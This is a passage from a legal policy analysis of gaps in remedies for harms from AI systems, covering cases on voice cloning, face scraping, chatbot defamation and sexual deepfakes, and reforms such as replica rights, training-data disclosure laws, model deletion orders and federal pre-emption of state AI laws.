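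The EU's Court of Justice rejected a minimum threshold of seriousness for data protection damages in 2023, but that ruling does not bind British courts. If the UK Supreme Court adopts one, a Londoner in Clearview's database could prove a breach and still receive no compensation.

### No complete gap among the eight

None of the eight cases is a complete gap, since the injured person always had some claim or a regulator had power to act.

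Four of the cases are partial gaps, where the remedy depends on who the person is or where they live. Greene has a claim that he would probably lack in a state without a right of publicity. Facebook users can object to training on their own posts but not on other people's posts about them. Photographers who cannot sue Stability in Britain over its training may still sue in the United States. People falsely accused by a chatbot can get a court order in Germany, but no American court appears to have awarded damages yet.

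Two gaps are temporary, at least in some places. New laws closed much of the gap over sexual images within a year of the Grok scandal, though they often don't cover pictures of people in bikinis. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's product liability rules will treat a chatbot like the one in Garcia's case as a product. The gaps in the other two cases, Clearview and Lovo, are mainly in enforcement.

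This count depends on a strict definition. If the test were whether the people harmed received money, nearly every case would fail, because only Garcia's settlement is likely to have included a payment to them.

The hypothetical case of the American whose sister blogged about his multiple sclerosis comes closest to a complete gap in the law. He has no realistic claim against the company that trained on her post, and state privacy regulators mostly cannot act when the information is public. That leaves little beyond the Federal Trade Commission's general power over unfair practices.

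### The view that existing law is enough

Some lawyers think the gaps in the law are exaggerated, because courts can apply old rules to new technology. The best evidence for this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology. In July 2026 it published a 130-page legal statement by six barristers, including Lavy and Munden. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with harm that nobody caused on purpose.

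SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT found "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not cover AI. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies. Where there is no contract, a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and the developer of a specialised application may be too. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability if someone else uses it in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way.

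Opaque AI systems make it harder to prove what caused an injury, but English judges have dealt with similar problems. They allowed workers who breathed asbestos under several employers to claim without proving which exposure caused their cancer. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, therefore told the Law Gazette that the gap over causation was more theoretical than real. "In the real world there's a user", he said, meaning someone who decided to deploy the AI.

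Identifying a user is a good answer to one meaning of "liability gap". Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission used the term for cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. But the people in the eight cases generally knew which company to blame. Their difficulty was that the law did not protect their face or voice, or did not compensate their kind of loss, and identifying a user does not change that.

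The statement's scope also limits what it can prove. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lists intellectual property and data protection among the subjects the drafters left out. Those exclusions cover most of the claims in five of the eight cases, leaving the false statements, Garcia's lawsuit and perhaps part of the Grok dispute.

The outcomes in those three would be mixed. A British family in Garcia's position could sue for negligence but probably could not claim under strict product liability, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not seem to cover pure software. The drafters acknowledge this, and the Law Commission plans to review the Act.

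Under English defamation law, Walters would generally not have had to prove that OpenAI was careless. But he would have had to show serious harm to his reputation, which is hard when the only reader did not believe the accusation. According to Whittaker, a developer will usually escape liability when someone deliberately misuses its system, unless the danger was obvious. The Grok plaintiffs would therefore have to show that the danger was obvious.

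*Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications* goes through the U.S. statutes one by one. It is a preliminary overview from an interested party, ACT | The App Association, which is a trade association for app developers. Some of the powers it lists are strong, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. The overview also includes BIPA, which applies in one state, and acknowledges that the law on copyright and training is unsettled. It covers many statutes, but this does not establish that a particular person can use any of them.

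*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) is more even-handed. It examines housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment, and finds that existing law covers AI at least partially, with a few gaps and ambiguities. For example, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons even if software made the decision. But most states do not stop an insurer from using data that merely correlate with a customer's religion.

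Their findings suggest that the critics may be right about many ordinary AI harms. Someone who applies for a loan or a job has a direct relationship with the company, in a field that legislators have regulated for decades. The eight cases mostly involve people without such a relationship.

Courts have adapted some rules. A New York judge applied a statute on portraits and voices to digital clones, and a Californian judge treated a synthetic voice like a human impersonator's. But courts can do this only if cases reach judgment, and only two of the eight disputes, Getty and Walters, have produced a trial court's final decision on whether the company was liable. Garcia settled, Lovo went bankrupt, and British courts have spent years considering whether the regulator had the power to fine Clearview.

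### Refusals that lawmakers intended

Other critics accept that some people have no claim but argue that lawmakers intended this. American free speech law is their best example. Brennen and colleagues explain that the First Amendment generally protects even false speech, apart from narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation. A federal judge blocked California's ban on election deepfakes in 2024 because it stifled the "free and unfettered exchange of ideas". Lawmakers have made comparable choices to support research, as in the EU's exception for text and data mining, and to protect the public domain, as in copyright's exclusion of facts.

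A choice of this kind should count for a lot if the reason behind it also applies to the AI system. Copyright leaves facts free so that people can write about one another, and a chatbot that accurately retells Tierney's blog does much the same thing. The reason applies less well to cloned voices. Copyright law permits people to imitate recordings, but the court in Bette Midler's case held that this permission does not limit a singer's claim to her own voice.

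Face scraping is similar. American privacy statutes exempt public information partly so that people can repeat what is already known, but people do not publish numerical templates of their own faces. California's exemption reflects this difference by excluding biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

Of the eight outcomes, Walters's defeat is the most likely to reflect a deliberate choice, because the rule that public figures must prove actual malice exists to protect public debate. He also lost under defamation law itself, not because one area of law left his claim to another. No similar purpose explains why British product liability law leaves out software. Parliament passed the Consumer Protection Act in 1987, so it is very unlikely to have meant to exempt companies that make companion chatbots.

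### Five invented scenarios from the University of Washington

Researchers have also looked for gaps by inventing cases. *Safeguarding human values* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2024) began with a workshop of ten experts in computer security, machine learning, language technology and law, two of whom were co-authors of the paper. The participants listed possible uses of AI, the people affected and the likely consequences. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno then wrote five scenarios and analysed them under American law, and three outside legal experts each commented once.

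The scenarios were as follows:

1. Only rich school districts can afford an excellent AI tutor.
2. A free AI tutor fosters hostility towards LGBTQIA+ people, and some students attack them.
3. Online communities adapt a writing tool until it produces insults about particular people.
4. A user named Riley becomes obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner, Alex, and ends up in hospital for self-harm.
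5. A later version lets Riley have a sexual relationship with the replica without Alex's knowledge.

The paper examines whether each of seven areas of law could hold the AI company accountable. Of the 35 answers, 26 were "unlikely" and nine were "maybe". It concludes that American law deals poorly with unintended or intangible harm, and works best where a targeted statute, such as BIPA or California's deepfake law, spares people from proving loss or causation.

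This method can show, before anyone is hurt, which part of a claim would probably fail, but not how common such failures are, because the authors chose unsettling stories and the ratings are their own predictions. They assumed that Section 230 would not protect AI companies and left out intellectual property. Seven of the 26 "unlikely" answers come from the first scenario, in which the company did nothing wrong and the students' complaint was really about how the state funds its schools.

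The last two scenarios also show that third parties do not always fare worse. Alex never used the service but has at least as many possible claims as Riley, because privacy and deepfake laws protect the person depicted.

Later events have overtaken some of the findings. One was that criminal law could not remedy virtual sexual abuse, but the Take It Down Act has since made it a federal crime to publish such images. The Act probably would not help Alex, because the company shows the replica only to Riley and does not publish it. Another finding was that product liability dealt only with physical injury. The Californian verdict against Meta and Google over addictive social media suggests that American liability law may reach further.

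The paper cited the view that warnings to users do not rule out a defamation claim. The Georgia judge gave OpenAI's warnings considerable weight in Walters's case, while the Delaware judge in Starbuck's case left the question open. Claimants can still sue under BIPA without proving loss, but *Clay* has greatly reduced what some of them can recover. No ruling in the Walters or Starbuck case has tested the assumption about Section 230.

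## Ways to close the gaps, tested on the cases

Some of Orla Tierney's claims failed because the law protected something other than her voice, others because the claim belonged to somebody else, and others because only the company had the evidence. Lawmakers have proposed reforms for each of these obstacles, but a reform that removes one usually leaves the others in place.

### New rights in voice and likeness

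The most direct fix is a statute that makes it unlawful to publish *digital replicas*, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The person imitated can then sue even if someone else owns the original recording or photograph.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) has applied since July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, not just singers' voices, and covers simulated voices. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes their voice or likeness without permission. They can also sue a company that supplies software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

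The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right throughout the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as McDermott reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September. The full Senate does not appear to have passed it since, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

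Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill in October 2026 that would ban sharing realistic imitations of people without their consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without asking her. She hoped the law would take effect at the turn of the year, but parliament still had to approve it.

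A government draft from 2025 had placed the new right in Denmark's Copyright Act. That is an odd place for it, since copyright protects authors' works and a person's face isn't one. But platforms already have procedures for removing material that infringes copyright, and the Michigan researchers' test on X showed how much faster these can be.

The table compares Tennessee's statute with the 2025 texts of the other two proposals, whose details may have changed since.

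| | Tennessee | NO FAKES Act | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness; supplying tools mainly for making one | Publishing an unauthorised replica; supplying tools mainly for copying particular people | Sharing a realistic imitation with the public |
| Exceptions for speech | News, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them | News, documentaries, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody | Satire, parody and social criticism, but not seriously harmful misinformation |
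| Protection after death | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if use continues | 50 years |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Approved in committee, blocked in the Senate | Proposed |

Critics worry that platforms would delete lawful parodies and news reports to avoid being sued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this objection to the NO FAKES Act in 2025, because platforms would have to act on a complaint before any court had decided whether an exception applied. The exceptions only partly solve this, because a platform that receives thousands of complaints will not check carefully whether each item qualifies. The 2025 text also included penalties for knowingly false complaints, which may deter some abuse.

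Supporters reply that doing nothing also causes harm. Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, recommends the Danish proposal as a starting point for Europe, because cheap and convincing impersonation should not deprive people of "meaningful control over their identities". The parody objection hardly applies to a company like Lovo, which sold cloned voices as a product and was not commenting on anyone.

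A replica statute would have helped the Lovo actors most. They could have challenged the sale of the clones directly, whereas New York's statute may cover only Lovo's advertisements. Even so, Lovo would have had no more money to pay damages. Tierney could have had a claim even in Kansas, without a contract or a famous voice. A court would still have to decide who must be able to recognise her, because the 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act requires only that a replica be "readily identifiable".

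David Greene would no longer have to argue about copyright pre-emption, because his claim would be federal, but he would still have to prove that Google's AI host speaks in his voice.

Replica laws do not require nudity, so in the Grok case they could cover the bikini pictures that most laws on intimate images miss. The Danish proposal would not cover a picture that a user makes but does not share. Replica laws would do little in the disputes over face scraping, AI training and false statements, because a faceprint, a trained model and a false written statement do not imitate anyone's voice or appearance.

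Protection after death could matter to families like Megan Garcia's. In March 2025 she learned that users of Character.AI had created chatbots imitating her dead son, using his name and picture. The company removed them under its own rules. A replica right that survived him might have let her demand their removal, at least if the chatbots had also imitated his voice. But long terms also have drawbacks. Under the Danish draft, a filmmaker who wanted to recreate a person's voice 49 years after their death might have needed the heirs' consent.

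### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Rights in a voice do not help someone who loses a job or money because an AI company was careless. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, was meant to make fault-based claims for such harm easier to prove. Unlike the product liability directive, it had no closed list of damage, and it could have covered discrimination where national law allowed compensation for it.

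Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, claimants would have had to prove that the company was at fault, that its fault influenced the AI system's output, and that this output caused the damage (Wachter 2024, *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*). The proposal would have made only the first two easier to prove.

Suppose a company's recruitment software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, rejects an applicant because of her foreign name. If she had enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court could have ordered the company to disclose its test records. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had neglected its duties. The court could then have presumed that this neglect influenced the rejection, though the company could have tried to rebut both presumptions. The applicant would still have had to prove, without the help of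 a presumption, that the rejection caused her damage.

Chatbots and recommendation systems generally do not count as high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have covered them. Wachter also criticises the directive for excluding cases in which a person makes the final decision. A company could have avoided the directive by having an employee approve whatever its software recommended.

She also objects more broadly to both liability directives because people cannot complain about discrimination they never notice, many harms are hard to express in money, and few people can afford to argue with experts about software. According to Commission figures she cites, European courts heard only 209 to 452 product liability cases a year. She therefore prefers measures that address the cause, such as bans, compulsory redesign, outside audits and recalls.

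Her point about unnoticed harm fits Clearview's hidden database better than Grok's public replies. But audits would not have compensated the people harmed in either case, so they cannot fully replace liability.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some members of the European Parliament considered the directive premature, as the Union had only just reformed product liability and nobody yet knew how well the reform would work. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would mainly benefit large technology companies. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year.

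The directive would probably not have changed any of the eight outcomes. Most of the liability claims were American, and the Europeans who sued or complained relied mainly on copyright, data protection or German personality rights, which did not require this kind of proof. The directive might have helped a French user who lost €20,000 after a chatbot gave careless financial advice, because French law can compensate purely financial losses caused by fault. Irish law rarely does, so Tierney would probably still have lost. In either country, the company could also have argued that the chatbot only gave advice and the user made the decision.

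### Regulators that work together

The European Union has gone further in making its regulators cooperate. The leading case began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from other websites and apps without the users' consent. The authority considered the practice an abuse of Meta's market power, partly because it violated the GDPR. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

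The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in July 2023, in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), holding that a competition authority may find a GDPR violation if needed to establish an abuse of market power. It must check whether a data protection authority or court has already ruled on the same conduct, and it may not contradict that ruling. If it has doubts, or if a data protection authority is investigating, it must consult that authority, which has to answer within a reasonable time. If it hears nothing, the competition authority may continue on its own. Meta dropped its appeal in October 2024.

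This ruling makes it harder for a company to escape by saying that another regulator is responsible. It also addresses companies' common complaint that several authorities may reach conflicting conclusions about the same conduct. But a competition authority still needs grounds under competition law, so it could not pursue a small company like Lovo, which had no market power to abuse.

Article 77 of the AI Act helps authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documents that companies must keep about certain high-risk AI systems. If the documents are not enough, these authorities can ask for a technical test of the system. An equality body could use Article 77 to investigate the recruitment software. Its practical value is limited for now, because amendments adopted in 2026 postponed most of the duties for such systems to December 2027. It also does not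 cover most chatbots and image generators.

Britain relies on voluntary cooperation between regulators. The communications, data protection and competition regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum helps them plan joint work but has no powers of its own. In 2021, a House of Lords committee recommended statutory duties to cooperate, but the forum remains voluntary.

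A legal duty to refer cases would go further. A regulator without the power to act would have to send a complaint to one that has it, and inform the legislature if no such regulator exists. People like Tierney could then complain without first learning how regulators divide their responsibilities. Regulators might object that this would burden them with weak complaints, but they could reject these after a brief review, as they already do.

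In the Grok case, such a duty would have added little, because the ICO was quick to investigate the standalone app, which Ofcom could not investigate. A referral would not have given the ICO Ofcom's stronger powers to get images taken down. In Clearview's British case, the company disputed whether the law applied to it, and cooperation could not have settled that. For the American whose sister blogged about his illness, a referral might lead only to the Federal Trade Commission, which does not have to act.

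### Finding out what is in the training data

Legislators have also tried to make AI companies disclose their training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and, among other things, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses.

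xAI sued California in December 2025 and argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. It does not appear to have had the law struck down. California can reply that naming a source differs from publishing the data or explaining how to build the model. That is a good answer where the source is widely known, but a company may have spent years finding an unusual dataset that its competitors would like to copy.

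The European Commission published a template for the AI Act's public summary of training content in July 2025. Large companies must describe their main datasets and list the top 10% of the website domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. A news site might be listed, but Tierney's school or blog probably would not be. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

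Wachter compares the AI Act's heavy reliance on transparency to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving them to buy filters. Her comparison fits photographers, who might learn from a summary that a company used their website but would gain no new right to stop it. Disclosure is more useful to someone who already has a claim and lacks only evidence.

If Meta had to name its sources of English speech, the Illinois narrators could check whether those sources included their audiobooks. However, AB 2013 applies only to systems the public can use, and Meta announced Voicebox in 2023 without releasing it. The narrators would still have to prove that training produced voiceprints.

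Neither disclosure law would have saved Getty's claim over training in Britain, because companies do not have to state in their summaries where they trained their models.

A stronger rule would let people ask about their own material. Senator Peter Welch introduced a bill to do this for copyright owners, the TRAIN Act, in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Copyright owners who believe in good faith that a company used their works could demand the relevant training records. If the company refused, a court could presume that it had copied the works. The bill would help the photographer in Cork if he owned the American copyright in Tierney's portrait, but it would not help Tierney, because only copyright owners could ask. Legislators could extend the idea to voices and personal data. Companies would then need a way to search their datasets for a particular person, which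 might require them to identify more people.

### Orders to delete a model

Even if a claimant proves that a company used data unlawfully, the company may be able to keep the resulting model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has addressed this by ordering companies to delete models as well as data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping pictures after people had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the pictures from closed accounts, the face templates made without proper consent, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

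The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use such systems for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received such data to do the same.

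The Rite Aid case is more useful to third parties, because the FTC relied mainly on unfairness rather than broken promises. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. People in Clearview's database could make a similar argument, since they cannot reasonably avoid being identifiable by their faces. But the FTC does not appear to have brought such a case against Clearview.

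Both companies settled, so no court ruled after a full trial on how far the FTC's power extends. The Commission has also become less inclined to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. The FTC can obtain orders like those against Everalbum and Rite Aid, but it might not seek them now.

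Ordering a company to delete a large model could be excessive, for example if hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot and its training data included one unlawful photograph. Regulators can often order something narrower, such as deleting a single cloned voice or leaving the disputed data out of the next version. Without any such order, companies may decide it is cheaper to train on unlawful data and pay later. Anthropic's settlement with book authors required the company to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models, partly because the judge had found the training itself lawful.

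An order to delete the two clones could have helped the actors in the Lovo case despite the company's bankruptcy. The assets for sale might include Lovo's voice models, and deleting the clones would prevent a buyer from selling the same voices again. The order would not remove clips that subscribers had already published.

Deletion orders can be hard to enforce. Authorities in Britain, Canada and several EU countries have told Clearview to delete data, but none is known to have made it comply fully. An order would also do little about models that thousands of people have already downloaded, such as Meta's Llama. In the Walters and Holmen cases, ChatGPT invented the claims at issue, so deleting particular training data might not have prevented them.

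### How a federal override could open new gaps

Most of the American claims that succeeded or went ahead relied on state law. Illinois protected faceprints, New York protected voices, and California let Greene pursue his publicity claim. Garcia sued under Florida's liability and consumer laws. If Congress displaced such laws without creating federal claims, people would lose remedies they now have.

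Copyright law leaves the protection of voices mainly to the states. If Congress barred states from regulating companies that make voice models, neither federal nor state law would give the voice actors a claim over the clones.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds.

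An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Its argument is strong, at least against a policy statement, which only explains how an agency reads the law.

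Political pressure can still weaken a law without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker version that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, is much narrower than the 2025 proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It covers developers of the most advanced AI models and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that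 use AI, so Garcia's claims and the Illinois biometric claims would probably survive.

Some state laws would be harder to classify. California's training data law requires transparency, but it concerns the contents of datasets more than the risk of a catastrophe. Tennessee's ban on cloning tools applies to developers but does not concern audits. The more narrowly courts read the override, the less likely it would be to remove an individual's remedy.

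On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revised version whose federal rules would override weaker state protections but let states keep stronger ones. She has not published the full text. The House bill and the NO FAKES Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January, though members can reintroduce both. The new House will have a Democratic majority.

There is a serious case for one national rule. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group profiled in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A start-up may not be able to afford lawyers to follow all of these laws. If companies do not want to build a separate product for a large state, that state can also end up regulating the whole country, including people who did not elect its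 legislators.

The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects if businesses adopt AI faster, so the estimate depends mostly on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also cannot show whether those benefits would justify taking away a particular person's claim.

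Clearview provides a better argument for a national rule. The proposed settlement gave an Illinois resident ten times as much as someone in Ohio for the same conduct. A federal biometric privacy statute could have given both people the same claim. But this supports creating a national right, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises uniform rules on "catastrophic risk", which would not help someone whose face or voice a company has copied.

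The NO FAKES Act would create a new federal right and override some state law. Its 2025 text would have displaced many state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but kept state replica laws that already existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's. Kansas residents would have gained a federal right, but their legislature would have had less freedom to give them a stronger one later.
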